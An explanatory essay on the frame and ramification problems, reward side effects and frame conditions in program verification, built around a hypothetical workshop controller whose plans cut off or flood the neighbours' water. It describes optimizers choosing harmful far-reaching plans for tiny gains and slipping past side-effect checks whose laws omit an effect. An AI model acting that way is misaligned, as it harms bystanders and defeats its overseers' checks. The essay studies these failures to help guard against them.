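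The example became known as the Yale shooting problem, after Hanks and McDermott's university, and a journal version followed in 1987. They found the same failure in three nonmonotonic logics. One repair, due to Yoav Shoham, selects stories in which abnormalities happen as late as possible, which keeps the gun loaded. This doesn't suit every case, since after a wait of several years one might well expect the gun to be unloaded. Hanks and McDermott objected more broadly that people had to know which story was correct before they could pick a rule that selected it.

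In logic, the ending in which the gun unloads itself is only a bad prediction. It would matter more if "change no more than necessary" were an instruction to an optimizer. Both endings satisfy that instruction equally well, so an optimizer able to unload the gun could bring about whichever ending scored higher on its criterion.

### Listing every cause

Other researchers avoided defaults by listing the actions that can produce each kind of change, rather than what each action leaves unchanged. Schubert, building on Andrew Haas, gives the example of a robot that walks across a room holding an object. If the robot stops holding something, it must have put it down or dropped it. Walking is neither, so the robot still has the object when it arrives. Roughly, the method turns every "if" in the description of effects into "if and only if".

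Reiter's *successor state axioms* of 1991 put the causes of change and the conditions for non-change into one statement per fluent. Suppose that Right(s) means that the workshop tank holds between 99 and 101 litres in situation s, and that do(a, s) is the situation after action a. Of the controller's 100 actions, only two affect this fluent: *fill*, which brings the tank to 100 litres and shuts the inlet, and *drain*, which empties it. The axiom is then

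$$\text{Right}(do(a,s)) \;\leftrightarrow\; a = \text{fill} \;\lor\; \big(\text{Right}(s) \land a \neq \text{drain}\big)$$

The tank's volume is right after an action exactly when the action was *fill*, or when the volume was already right and the action wasn't *drain*. The other 98 actions don't have to be mentioned. Painting the tank, for example, is neither, so the volume is right afterwards if and only if it was right before. Describing a world with 1,000 fluents takes 1,000 such axioms instead of nearly 100,000, plus a rule that actions with different names are different actions. Without that rule, painting could be draining under another name.

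All this assumes that somebody has listed every cause of change. If the tank has a slow leak that the author forgot, the axiom wrongly implies that a full tank will still be full in the morning. Schubert mainly considered worlds that are predictable and causally insulated from outside, and accepted that the standard explanations of a change sometimes fail in real life.

Where the assumption does hold, a list of causes can be more careful than a default. Schubert imagines a robot that drops an object, which will break if it is fragile, but nobody knows whether it is. Using a logic that minimizes change, we would conclude that the object doesn't break and therefore wasn't fragile, although there is no evidence for either. From a list of causes, we can infer only that if the object broke, the robot must have dropped it, which leaves open whether it broke. This is an advantage for anyone who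 will rely on a controller's forecasts of its own side effects, because a controller that assumed nothing changed whenever it lacked information would underestimate those effects.

### Why the technical problem counts as solved

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved". Researchers have several workable ways to state briefly what stays the same. The problem is no longer an obstacle to logic-based AI, though researchers still publish improvements.

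Reiter's old default also came back into favour. Hanks and McDermott had attached their default to abnormality, so, as Lifschitz observes, they never refuted Reiter's version. In 1987 other researchers noticed that the programming language Prolog already handled rules much like Reiter's, and later software could find all the consistent outcomes of such rules automatically. By 2001 a program used a version of the default to check whether the Space Shuttle could still manoeuvre after several parts of its control system had failed. Its builders preferred the default to a list of causes because flipping one switch had many indirect effects, which are hard to include in such a list.

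Besides describing non-change briefly, a program has to efficiently compute what stays the same. *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus* (Thielscher, 1999) treats this as a separate, inferential frame problem that successor state axioms leave open. Most practical programs update only the entries that an action changes, which the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. Schubert argued that this strategy is logically sound given a complete list of causes.

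These methods don't address the wider problem that concerns philosophers, which is how a robot could ever know that it had considered everything its action might affect. Jerry Fodor compared this to "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". The technical solutions start from a finished list of fluents and causes, so somebody must already have decided what belongs on it.

### Predicting non-change and requiring it

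For someone writing a goal, the solution has a more immediate limitation. It lets a controller *predict* that the neighbours will still have water, but it gives the controller no reason to make sure that they do. Here is the axiom for the neighbours' supply, in a world where *seize* cuts it off and *reconnect* restores it:

$$\text{Supply}(do(a,s)) \;\leftrightarrow\; a = \text{reconnect} \;\lor\; \big(\text{Supply}(s) \land a \neq \text{seize}\big)$$

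From this the controller can infer that painting the tank won't affect the neighbours and that seizing the supply will leave them without water. The axiom is true whichever action the controller takes, so Plan B doesn't violate it. A controller with a perfect solution to the frame problem would foresee what Plan B does to the neighbours and would still choose it for the extra 0.0099.

*Learning preferences by looking at the world* (Shah and Krasheninnikov, 2019) makes the same point about a robot that takes the shortest route to a door and breaks a vase on the way. The robot understands all the consequences of its actions, but it breaks the vase because its reward is only for reaching the door.

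The axioms do help an author who has already decided what to protect. If the neighbours' supply must stay on until noon, the axiom identifies *seize* as the action to forbid. Software engineers write similar requirements, called frame conditions, to specify what a procedure may modify. But using the author's list of causes to forbid actions makes it more important that the list is complete. A cause missing from a list used only for prediction makes some forecasts wrong. Here it is a permitted way to cut off the water, and an optimizer that knows the plumbing better than the author may find it.

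### When a search chooses the events

In 1973 Hayes based his hope for a general solution on a claim about the world, that most planned events make only small, local changes. If this is true, actions can be described briefly, and a program that assumes persistence will usually be right. It also seems to help with keeping goals bounded, since a typical plan would then disturb very little.

That second step is doubtful when a strong search picks the plan. This is an inference from Hayes's premise, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose that one plan in 1,000 reaches beyond the workshop, and that these far-reaching plans all score slightly better than the local ones. An optimizer that picks the best of ten random plans has about a 1% chance of choosing a far-reaching one. With 1,000 plans the chance is about 63%, and with 5,000 it is over 99%. Because 99.9% of the available plans are local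 in all three cases, Hayes's premise can be true of the available plans even when it is false of the plan that gets carried out.

The result assumes that reaching further helps, which is sometimes false. A plan that touches fewer things has fewer ways to go wrong, and a search that took this into account might favour local plans more strongly than chance would. But reaching further needn't help much for a search to prefer it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) warn in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that an agent whose objective covers one aspect of its environment might cause major disruption elsewhere for "even a tiny advantage" at its task. Plan B is an example of this.

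Hayes's premise also concerns only single events, so it doesn't limit how much a whole plan can change. Each step of Plan B could satisfy it, such as when the controller sends a message, turns a valve or changes a password. If each of 300 steps alters three fluents, every step is local by any reasonable standard, but together they can alter as many as 900 of the 1,000 fluents. This isn't a problem for the logic, because each axiom still gives the right prediction after each step.

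### Fridgeons

Fodor attacked the premise in another way, by asking what "most things" means. In his example, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, every particle in the universe is a *fridgeon* while Fodor's fridge is running, and none is while it is off. Switching off the fridge therefore changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Whether most things stay the same after an action depends on which properties we agree to count.

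This is harmless as logic, because a single short statement can describe what the switch does to fridgeons, as Murray Shanahan, who wrote a standard book on the frame problem, pointed out. The difficulty is explaining why fridgeons shouldn't count. It resembles the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a word that applies to green things before a certain future date and to blue things after it. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so past evidence alone doesn't explain why we expect the next one to be green.

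Schubert remarks that Fodor seems to want a proof that the right vocabulary exists and a method for an agent to find it, while most AI researchers are more practical. They use fluents such as position and colour because these allow short, accurate axioms. This seems a sufficient answer for prediction, since we can recognise a poor vocabulary by its long axioms or bad forecasts.

An author who tells a controller to change as little as possible needs a better answer, because the choice of fluents affects what the controller does. Suppose it can fill the tank with its own pump, which changes three fluents in the workshop (the pump's temperature, the meter reading and the position of the inlet), or siphon water from the neighbours' pipe, which changes only one, their supply. The controller would siphon the water because that changes fewer fluents. If the author had instead given each of the neighbours'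 twelve taps its own fluent, siphoning would change twelve, and the controller would use the pump. Both descriptions represent the same physical situation and may predict the outcome equally well. Amodei and colleagues give a similar example, in which the choice of representation could determine whether a spinning fan counts as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

### The same gap in reward functions

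In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues say that avoiding side effects seems intuitively related to the frame problem. Their example is again the box and the vase. A designer who thinks of the vase can penalize breaking it. But the robot might also short out a socket or damage the walls, and the designer may not be able to anticipate and penalize every such disruption. The designer really wanted something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

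Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) develop the comparison in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, writing that a reward is likely to specify the task but may leave out the *frame properties*, the things the agent should not do. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) divide a reward into a task part and an environment part, which covers how the agent should behave whatever its task is. The environment part is easier to get wrong because designers have thought about the job they are building the agent for, while the environment part has to cover everything else that could happen.

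The comparison has a limit. In logic, if nobody mentions an object's colour, the program can't infer what happens to it, but a default can fill the gap because colours mostly persist. In a reward function, an unmentioned vase has a value of exactly zero. Vases usually stay whole when nobody touches them, but this doesn't determine what they are worth, which has to come from what people want.

Shah and colleagues propose to get it from the state of the world when the robot arrives. People have been living there, and the vase is still whole, which suggests that they took care not to break it. Their algorithm considers possible rewards θ for a person, Alice, who has been acting in the room for some time. For each one, it adds up the probabilities of all the histories that end in the state $s_0$ that the robot finds:

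$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{histories ending in } s_0} p(\text{history} \mid \theta)$$

It looks for the θ that maximizes this probability and adds the result to the reward the designer specified, with a weight to balance the two.

In small grid worlds, the robot went around the vase without being told to. Another test added a toy train that runs by itself and breaks if the robot steps on it. A rival method, which penalized any departure from the initial state, broke the train immediately so that it would stay where it was. Optimizing literally for "leave everything else as it is" can lead to this kind of damage. The robot using the inferred reward left the train running, because that reward put no weight on the train's position and a negative weight on breaking it.

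The inferred reward mixes what Alice was trying to do with what she wanted to keep. If Alice's room is messy, the robot may infer that she doesn't value tidiness, even when she has just asked it to clean. Shah and colleagues suggest, as future work, separating out the part about what she wanted to keep (the frame part) and combining only that with the specified reward. Shah and Krasheninnikov add that the frame part is largely the same for many people, so an algorithm might learn it by comparing people who have different tasks.

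The method also relies on a known model of how the world works and on features that the researchers chose by hand, such as the number of broken vases. Fodor's question about vocabulary therefore still applies, and the researchers answered it themselves when they chose the features.

The algorithm fails in one of Shah and colleagues' own tests. When the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, its being intact was almost no evidence of her wishes, and the robot broke it. The robot did avoid the vase when it was unsure where Alice had started, because some of the possible routes then passed close by. Shah and colleagues also give a larger example. People want oxygen in the atmosphere, but they didn't put it there, so the algorithm would not infer that they want to keep it. Shah and colleagues consider this a minor problem for household robots and a potentially important one for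 more capable systems. Similarly, if nobody in the workshop has ever been able to cut off the neighbours' water, the fact that it is still running gives the controller very little evidence about whether anyone there would mind if it stopped.

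## Tracing indirect effects: the ramification problem

Plan C floods the neighbours' cellar through an overflow pipe, although no step of the plan is "flood the cellar". A *ramification* is an indirect effect like this one, which follows from the laws of the domain but is not listed with the action. The *ramification problem* is how to work out such effects. It affects anyone who relies on a list of causes. The list for the cellar has to include opening the inlet, but an author who is thinking about tanks may omit it.

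Listing indirect effects by hand also takes too long. Thielscher (1997), in *Ramification and Causality*, imagines a switch shared by n circuits, each with its own second switch and bulb. The effect of flipping the shared switch depends on how all the other switches are set, so covering every combination takes $2^{n+1}$ rules, or 2,048 for ten circuits. The same information fits in ten general laws, one per circuit, stating that the bulb is on exactly when both switches are closed. Lin (2003), in *Compiling Causal Theories to Successor State Axioms and STRIPS-Like Systems*, gives the example of a large C program, where it is hard to work out how changing the value of one pointer affects all the others, but easy to state the principle that pointers to the same memory location have the same value.

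So it is better to write down laws and derive the effects from them. Laws can also prevent an action from succeeding, which leads to the related *qualification problem* of how to state the conditions an action needs without listing everything that could prevent it.

### The smallest lawful change

One way to derive effects is to extend the assumption that things persist. A program makes the action's direct effect true, then chooses the lawful state that differs least from the old one. Ginsberg and Smith's *Reasoning about action. I* (1988) proposes a version of this, the possible worlds approach, for domains where nobody can anticipate every situation. The approach describes the world as a list of sentences, some protected because they are laws. To predict what an action does, a program keeps as many of the old sentences as it can without contradicting the laws or the action's effects, then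 adds the effects.

However, the smallest change to a description may not be the smallest change to the world. Winslett's *Reasoning about Action Using a Possible Models Approach*, also from 1988, shows this with a living room in which objects stand either on the floor or on one of two ventilation ducts. The description puts the television on one duct, a birdcage on the other and a magazine on the floor. Both ducts are taken, so a newspaper must be on the floor too, but the description doesn't include this fact. When a robot moves the television to the floor, Ginsberg and Smith's method keeps the magazine where it is but allows the newspaper to move to the free duct, only because the newspaper's position was implied rather than listed.

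Winslett's alternative, the possible models approach, compares states instead of sentences:

1. Take each state of the world that the description allows.
2. Find every lawful state in which the action's direct effects are true.
3. Discard any state that makes all the changes another candidate makes, and more besides.

The last step compares sets of changes, not their number. Two changes don't beat three unless the three include those two.

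This treats the newspaper and the magazine alike, but it still allows strange outcomes. Moving the television to the floor has six possible results, and in five of them another object moves onto the vacated duct by itself. These results are allowed because they keep the duct blocked, which avoids a change. Winslett rules them out by ranking the variables, so that the program gives higher priority to avoiding changes of position than changes in airflow. The preference for small changes is a guess about how the world behaves, whereas an impact penalty makes small changes part of the agent's goal.

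### Two switches and a light

A simpler example shows why guessing the smallest change isn't enough. Thielscher describes a circuit with a battery, two switches and a light, governed by one law:

$$\text{switch}_1 \land \text{switch}_2 \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{light}$$

The light is on exactly when both switches are closed. At the start, switch 1 is open, switch 2 is closed and the light is off. Somebody closes switch 1. That is the direct effect, and it leaves four combinations of the other two variables:

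| Switch 2 | Light | Lawful? | What has changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| closed | on | yes | switch 1, light |
| open | off | yes | switch 1, switch 2 |
| closed | off | no | switch 1 |
| open | on | no | switch 1, switch 2, light |

Two states are lawful. In one, the light comes on, as expected. In the other, switch 2 opens by itself and the light stays off. Each state involves one change besides the one to switch 1, and neither set of changes contains the other, so the minimal-change method accepts both.

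The problem is how the method uses the law. If we see that switch 1 is closed and the light is off, we can correctly infer from this evidence that switch 2 is open. But it doesn't follow that closing switch 1 while the light is off would *make* switch 2 open, and the formula alone does not distinguish evidence from causes.

The same problem arises in McIlraith's (1997) model of part of a power plant, from *A Closed-Form Solution to the Ramification Problem (Sometimes)*. In the model, water flows if the pump is on and both the pump and its power supply are working. Turning on the pump then has three minimal outcomes: the water flows, the power supply fails, or the pump breaks. A workshop controller that forecast this way couldn't tell whether its ordinary plan would fill the tank or ruin the equipment.

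Ranking the variables helps with the two switches, because a program can be set to favor changing lights over changing switches. Thielscher shows that the ranking fails in a slightly larger circuit. Switch 1 now connects to the light when it is up and to a relay (an electrically operated switch) when it is down. The relay activates when switch 1 is down and a third switch is closed, and it then pulls switch 2 open. Initially switch 1 is down, switch 2 is closed, switch 3 is open, and both the light and the relay are off. Closing switch 3 should activate the relay, which then opens switch 2. But the laws also permit switch 1 to move up instead, leaving the relay off and turning the light on. Either way one more switch moves, so favoring changes to lights doesn't rule out the wrong outcome. Switch 2 would have to rank high in the light's circuit and low in the relay's. A third rank would repair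 this example, but choosing it already requires analyzing what affects what, and larger circuits could need more and more ranks.

### Requiring a cause

Several researchers concluded that the laws have to include the direction of causation. *Embracing Causality in Specifying the Indirect Effects of Actions* (Lin, 1995) introduces a predicate, Caused(p, v, s), which means that something causes the proposition p to have truth value v in state s. With it, an author can write that a switch in the up position causes a lamp to be on, without also writing that a dark lamp causes the switch to move.

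In the same year, McCain and Turner's *A Causal Theory of Ramifications and Qualifications* (1995) put the repair in a single word. Earlier accounts had defined a ramification as a change that performing the action *implies*. McCain and Turner replaced "implies" with "causes". They write laws as one-way rules, such as φ ⇒ ψ, which allow a program to infer ψ from φ but not to infer that φ is false from ψ being false. If S is the old state, E the direct effects and C the set of rules, then S′ is a possible next state exactly when

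$$S' = \{\, L : (S \cap S') \cup E \,\vdash_C\, L \,\}$$

Here L ranges over the basic facts, each of which says whether a fluent is true or false, and $S \cap S'$ contains the facts that the old and new states share. In words, every fact in the new state must have persisted from the old one, be a direct effect, or follow from such facts by the rules.

In the circuit, two closed switches cause the light to be on, and an open switch causes it to be off. In the expected outcome, switch 2 stayed closed, switch 1 is closed as a direct effect, and the rules imply that the light is on. All three facts are explained, so the state passes. In the strange outcome, the light stayed off and switch 1 is closed, but nothing explains why switch 2 is open, because no rule has a switch's position as its conclusion. The state therefore fails.

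McCain and Turner also prove that replacing each ordinary statement "if φ then ψ" with the causal rule φ ⇒ ψ never allows a next state that minimal change would exclude.

The causal rule sometimes eliminates every candidate next state, which makes the action impossible. Suppose that being dead causes a turkey not to walk, and somebody tries to make a dead turkey walk. Under minimal change, the turkey comes back to life, because that is the smallest lawful change. Under the causal rule, there is no next state, because nothing causes the turkey to be alive.

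An author still has to decide which laws produce effects and which block actions. In another of McCain and Turner's examples, an emperor decrees that at most one of two blocks may be yellow. The second block is yellow, and somebody tries to paint the first one yellow. If the author writes the decree as a law that produces effects, painting the first block changes the colour of the second, but if the author writes it as a law that blocks actions, nobody can paint the first block yellow.

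Someone trying to protect the neighbours could make the emperor's mistake by adding "the neighbours have water" to the controller's laws. If the controller treats this as a law that produces effects, it will predict that the neighbours will still have water after it seizes their supply. If it treats it as a law that blocks actions, it will predict that it cannot seize the supply. Both predictions are false, because the controller can still turn the valve and take the water. A list of laws is therefore a poor place for a prohibition unless something outside the controller's forecasts enforces it.

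### Following a chain of effects

Indirect effects can have their own indirect effects. In Thielscher's example, someone turns off a light, someone else runs into a chair in the dark, the chair falls into a television, and the television implodes and sets off a fire alarm. As a rough guide, Thielscher counts everything that happens before anyone has a chance to act again as one step, and treats anything later as a delayed effect.

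Thielscher traces a chain using statements of the form "ε causes ρ if Φ", where ε is a change that has just happened, ρ is a further change and Φ is a condition. For example, "closing switch 1 causes the light to come on if switch 2 is closed". A program first applies the action's direct effects, even if the result breaks some law. It then applies the causal statements one at a time, recording each new effect, until it reaches a state that breaks no laws. If it can't reach one, the action is impossible.

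A procedure generates these statements from the laws and a list of which variables can directly influence which others, so the author doesn't have to write each one. For the two-switch circuit, the list contains only "switch 1 may influence the light" and "switch 2 may influence the light", and the procedure produces four causal statements. In the larger circuit, the author doesn't need to state that switch 3 can affect switch 2, because the program derives this effect through the relay.

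Tracing the intermediate steps can also reveal effects that comparing the start and finish would miss. In another circuit, closing switch 1 powers both the light and the relay, and the relay then opens switch 2, which cuts off the light. The light is off before and after, but it may flash briefly. If a nearby detector stays on permanently once it detects light, the flash can turn it on, so there are two possible outcomes, one with the detector on and one with it off. The outcome with the detector on contains every change in the other outcome plus one more, so a minimal-change method discards it, and so does McCain and Turner's. Thielscher's method finds both outcomes. It also finds every outcome that McCain and Turner's does, provided no rule has an "or" in its conclusion.

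The tank could leave a trace in the same way. If the pump starts with a surge, a few litres may go down the overflow before the level settles at 100. By the end, the level is right and the overflow has stopped, but the cellar is wet.

Following chains of effects has its own weakness, which Thielscher illustrates in *Reasoning About Actions* with a bowl of soup on a table. Lifting one side of the table spills the soup, but lifting both sides together does not. A program that works through the effects one at a time may record that the left side is in the air before it records the same for the right. The table then appears tilted, and the program wrongly infers that the soup has stained the tablecloth. Applying all the instantaneous effects before any that take a moment to develop fixes this, but whoever writes the laws must then also specify which ones act instantly, because a law's form doesn't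 show it.

Herzig and Varzinczak, in *An assessment of actions with indeterminate and indirect effects*, found that the main causal approaches they examined all fail when an action's effects are both indirect and not fully determined. An everyday example is a worn overflow pipe that may or may not leak.

### Working out the effects in advance

For some sets of laws, a program can do all this tracing once, before any planning starts. McIlraith's method requires that the laws contain no cycles, so that the fluents form layers and each depends only on fluents in earlier layers. The method gathers everything that can change a fluent, directly or through a law, and assumes that nothing else can. It then replaces each reference to the state after the action with conditions on the action and the state before it. The result is one successor state axiom per fluent that includes the indirect effects.

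Here is a small version for the cellar. Let Open mean that the inlet is open and Wet that the cellar is wet. Suppose that the tank is already full, so that an open inlet always means a wet cellar, and that nothing dries the cellar. The actions *open* and *shut* control the inlet. Before the replacement, the axioms are

$$\text{Open}(do(a,s)) \;\leftrightarrow\; a = \text{open} \;\lor\; \big(\text{Open}(s) \land a \neq \text{shut}\big)$$

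$$\text{Wet}(do(a,s)) \;\leftrightarrow\; \text{Open}(do(a,s)) \;\lor\; \text{Wet}(s)$$

The axiom for the cellar still refers to the inlet *after* the action. Substituting the inlet's own axiom gives

$$\text{Wet}(do(a,s)) \;\leftrightarrow\; a = \text{open} \;\lor\; \big(\text{Open}(s) \land a \neq \text{shut}\big) \;\lor\; \text{Wet}(s)$$

Now *open* appears among the causes of a wet cellar, although the author only wrote a law about pipes.

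McIlraith proves that the compiled axioms agree with a minimal-change method that protects earlier layers first, as long as the laws never make a fluent both true and false. The axioms can become very long, so a program may instead stop before the substitution and finish the work when needed. The ban on cycles also excludes equipment with feedback, such as a float valve, where the water level shuts the inlet that raises it. Lin's later system accepts cyclic laws, but some effects may then be indeterminate, and the program can only give limits on what might happen.

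Sharafi and Shahbazi (2026), in *Alternating Abduction and Planning over Temporal Dynamic Knowledge Graphs*, derive indirect effects without any causal rules. A knowledge graph is a database of facts, such as that Amir has a pass. An *ontology* adds definitions and general laws, and a program called a *reasoner* works out what follows. Suppose that the ontology defines "cleared" as "trained and holding a pass". If Amir is trained and an action gives him a pass, he becomes cleared, although the action's description doesn't mention clearance. If $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of stated facts, D the facts an action deletes and I the facts it inserts, the new set is

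$$\mathcal{A}' = (\mathcal{A} \setminus D) \cup I$$

The reasoner derives everything else from $\mathcal{A}'$ and the ontology. Sharafi and Shahbazi prove that if the new state is consistent, a fact can become derivable only if the action actually added something. A fact stops being derivable only if every minimal set of stated facts that supported it has lost a member. So Amir stays cleared until he loses every basis for his clearance.

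The theorem assumes that the ontology stays fixed, that actions delete only stated facts, and that the reasoner's answers are exact after every update. An implementation can break the last condition even when the ontology is sound. Five reasoners gave identical results on six benchmarks, but some have a faster mode that updates earlier conclusions instead of starting afresh, and the modes tested answered some questions wrongly after facts were deleted.

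There is still a causal direction, but it now depends on which facts the author states and which the ontology defines. For the two-switch circuit, the author would state the switches' positions and define the light as on when both are closed. If switch 2 is already closed, closing switch 1 then turns on the light. But if "the light is off" were also a stated fact, and the action didn't delete it, closing switch 1 would produce a contradiction.

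Sharafi and Shahbazi's method reports contradictions without repairing them. In their example, an action makes an A into a B, but the ontology allows nothing to be both. One could resolve the contradiction by refusing the action or by no longer classifying the thing as an A. The ontology doesn't determine which, so the author has to choose, as with the emperor's decree.

### Laws that nobody wrote down

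All these methods start from laws that somebody has supplied. Thielscher notes in a footnote that we can't expect to derive an indirect effect if the description contains no hint of it. McIlraith explicitly assumes that the axioms are complete, meaning that they cover every way an action can directly or indirectly change a fluent. McIlraith considers this reasonable for industrial equipment, which has a fixed number of parts in a controlled environment, but not for every domain. The workshop might meet this assumption, but the street, where outside effects happen, is much less likely to.

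The same limit applies to Sharafi and Shahbazi's theorem that nothing changes without a cause, because the theorem concerns what the ontology entails. If the ontology doesn't connect the inlet to the cellar, every forecast will show the cellar staying dry, however much water is actually in it.

So the theorems establish which effects follow from given laws, but they don't limit how far the real effects may go beyond those. The consequence for a strong optimizer is an inference, but a fairly short one. Suppose a program computes each plan's indirect effects and rejects any plan that changes something outside the workshop. Of 1,000 plans that would affect the neighbours, the program's laws reveal the effect in 990. The program therefore stops 99% of such plans picked at random, but a strong search will still choose one of the other ten if it scores better than every plan that stays in the workshop.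 Better laws might cut the ten to one, but the search would still choose that one if it scored best. This can happen without the optimizer trying to evade the check, because the check rejects only plans whose outside effects the author of the laws foresaw.

How likely this is depends on where the optimizer gets its model of the world. A controller that plans using only the author's laws can't aim for an effect those laws leave out, so it would cause one only by accident. But a controller that learns from experience might discover that drawing water at full rate lowers the pressure in the street, which shuts off the neighbours' boiler. The neighbours then stop running hot water, and the workshop gets a steadier supply. If the author's laws don't mention pressure, this plan counts as affecting nobody.

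One remedy is to forecast side effects from what the optimizer has learned rather than from the author's laws. This might expose the boiler plan, but only if the forecast draws on the same knowledge as the planning. *ProRAC* (2025), a method in which language models work out the state of the world after each action, gives some reason for caution. When an action affected several objects, the models sometimes updated only some of them and missed the indirect effects. They also sometimes changed unrelated objects or invented preconditions that made a possible action look impossible. Newer models probably make fewer of these mistakes. But if a system uses the link between water pressure and boilers when planning and misses it when forecasting, the neighbours are no better protected than they would be by the author's list.

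## Turning "nothing else changes" into a requirement that can be checked

A forecast of side effects doesn't restrict anyone, however good the laws behind it. Software engineers need a restriction, because a programmer who calls someone else's procedure wants to be sure that it won't change the rest of the data. They describe a procedure with a *specification*, made up of a *precondition* (what must be true before the procedure runs) and a *postcondition* (what will be true afterwards). A program called a *verifier* tries to prove that every run that starts with the precondition true ends with the postcondition true.

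Alexander Borgida, John Mylopoulos and Raymond Reiter pointed out in 1993, and again in *On the Frame Problem in Procedure Specifications* (1995), that a specification like this doesn't exclude other changes. Suppose the workshop's computer stores two numbers of litres, `tank` and `neighbours`. The precondition is that `tank` is between 0 and 100 and `neighbours` is at least 100. The postcondition is that `tank` is 100. This procedure meets the specification:

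```
neighbours = neighbours - (100 - tank);
tank = 100;
```

The tank ends at 100 every time, so a verifier accepts the code, although it takes up to 100 litres from the neighbours.

### Listing what may change

The usual fix is a *frame condition*, a list of everything the procedure may modify. Many specification languages call it a *modifies* or *assigns* clause. If the clause is `modifies tank`, the verifier rejects the procedure above because of its first line. The clause doesn't have to mention the neighbours or anything else that must stay unchanged. Successor state axioms are short for a similar reason, but they only describe what an action changes, whereas a verifier rejects code that breaks a modifies clause.

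Borgida, Mylopoulos and Reiter preferred to borrow from those axioms and list, for each variable, the procedures that may change it. They thought this would also remind specification writers of things they had left out.

A procedure that fills the tank draws water from the mains, so an accurate clause would be `modifies tank, mains`. Listing the mains provides part of the written allowance that the tank criterion lacks, but it permits any change to them, including emptying them. Limiting the amount also requires a postcondition, such as that `mains` falls by exactly as much as `tank` rises.

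The list also works only if different names refer to different things. In languages such as C, a *pointer* is a variable that holds a memory address, and two pointers can hold the same address. If the tank's pointer and the neighbours' pointer do, a procedure that writes only through the tank's pointer can change the neighbours' number without breaking the clause.

### The frame rule

*Separation logic*, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn and others developed around 2000, deals with this by describing pieces of memory. The formula $t \mapsto 40$ describes a memory with just one cell, at address t, which holds 40. The formula $P * R$ means that the memory splits into two parts that don't overlap, with P true of one and R true of the other. As in older program logics, $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$ means that program C, started where P is true, ends where Q is true if it ends at all. The *frame rule* is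 then

$$\frac{\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}}{\{P * R\}\; C\; \{Q * R\}}$$

If C takes P to Q using only its own memory, it also takes P together with R to Q together with R. The lecture notes *Software Specification* add the side condition that C must not modify any variable mentioned in R.

Let cell t hold the tank's volume and cell n the neighbours'. The command $[t] := 100$ writes 100 into the cell at address t, so

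$$\{t \mapsto 40\}\;\; [t] := 100 \;\;\{t \mapsto 100\}$$

Choosing $n \mapsto 500$ as R gives

$$\{t \mapsto 40 * n \mapsto 500\}\;\; [t] := 100 \;\;\{t \mapsto 100 * n \mapsto 500\}$$

The neighbours still have 500 litres, although the original proof didn't mention them. R could just as well describe a million cells. O'Hearn (2019) credits the rule with making this kind of reasoning scale, because a proof needs to cover only the resources a program accesses, which he calls its *footprint*.

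The star matters because an ordinary "and" doesn't require the cells to be different. "Address t holds 40 and address n holds 40" can be true when t and n are the same address, and then writing 100 to t would also change the neighbours' number.

Locality holds here because accessing a cell outside the available memory counts as an error, and $\{P\}\,C\,\{Q\}$ also requires C to run without errors. Suppose a greedy program performs $[t] := 100$ and then $[n] := 0$, starting in a memory that contains only cell t. Its second step is an error, so the claim that it takes $t \mapsto 40$ to $t \mapsto 100$ is false, even though the tank's cell ends up holding 100. To prove anything useful about this program, its author has to include n in the precondition, where everyone can see it. A program that runs without error when only t exists cannot depend on reading or writing n, so it leaves n unchanged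 when n exists.

A stronger optimizer doesn't weaken this protection. Suppose a controller searches billions of programs, but the workshop runs only those that a sound verifier has proved to need only cell t. Programs that also write to n may score higher in the search, but none will pass the verifier.

But the guarantee covers only what the model contains. *Local Reasoning about Shared Mutable Data Structure*, by O'Hearn, Reynolds and Yang, describes a memory with numbered addresses and operations to look up, update, allocate and free cells. The model leaves out the time and electricity these operations use and the heat they produce, so the frame rule would apply equally to a program that ran at full power for a week before writing 100 into t. Later versions of the logic can count running time as a resource, but someone has to decide to include it.

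Real memory can also break the rule. In some chips, reading one row repeatedly and quickly flips bits in nearby rows, an effect called Rowhammer. More importantly for the workshop, writing to a cell may open a valve, which could affect the neighbours' water even though the proof guarantees that their number in the computer's memory stays the same.

### Letting machines write the frame conditions

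Writing specifications by hand is slow, so researchers have started to use language models. In *AutoFraming*, Zhou, Luo and Xu (2026) show how a frame condition written this way can pass a verifier and still be inadequate. Their example is a C function that adds the first two numbers in a list and stores the total at an address chosen by the caller. It copies the first number to that address, then adds the second. An earlier tool, Preguss, specified that the function may modify only the chosen address, and the verifier proved the specification in full. For the list 3, 5 the total should be 8, but if the caller chooses the address of the second number, the first step replaces the 5 with a 3 and the total is 6. The specification should also have required that the list and the chosen address not overlap, which is what the star expresses in separation logic.

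AutoFraming works this out from the code before it involves a language model. It builds a graph that combines the code's syntax, its order of execution and the dependencies between values. From the graph it extracts:

- the memory that the function may write to;
- the inputs that can affect each written value;
- the pairs of pointers that could cause trouble if they overlapped.

Fixed rules turn this information into clauses. The language model writes the rest of the specification and revises it when a proof fails, but the system rejects any revision that deletes or weakens a frame clause.

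Zhou and colleagues tested AutoFraming on 84 functions from real C programs, including parts of an embedded operating system and a parser for security certificates. They counted a frame condition as error-free if the verifier reported no missing or incomplete clause, proved everything about the function's writes within the time limit, and found no mismatch in the dependencies. AutoFraming succeeded on 78 functions (92.9%) with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 77 with GPT-5.2. Preguss succeeded on only 28, although the verifier proved 94.0% of the statements it had to check for Preguss's specifications. In 51 of Preguss's 56 failures, the frame clause was missing or incomplete. On 51 textbook-style functions, AutoFraming's best result was 49 (96.1%), compared with 41 for Preguss.

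The fixed rules accounted for much of the gain. Without them, AutoFraming succeeded on only 54 of the 84 functions, and a version that used only the language model and verifier feedback succeeded on 53. One of the errors Zhou and colleagues found in the reduced versions was a clause stating that a function modified nothing when it wrote two outputs.

They warn that an accepted specification may still have an unnecessarily strict precondition. A more basic limitation for keeping a goal bounded is that AutoFraming starts from the code, so its clauses describe what a function does, which may not be what anybody wanted. Given the procedure that drains the neighbours, it should list both `tank` and `neighbours` as modified, and the verifier should accept this. The result would still be useful to an author who had already written `modifies tank`, because the two lists would differ.

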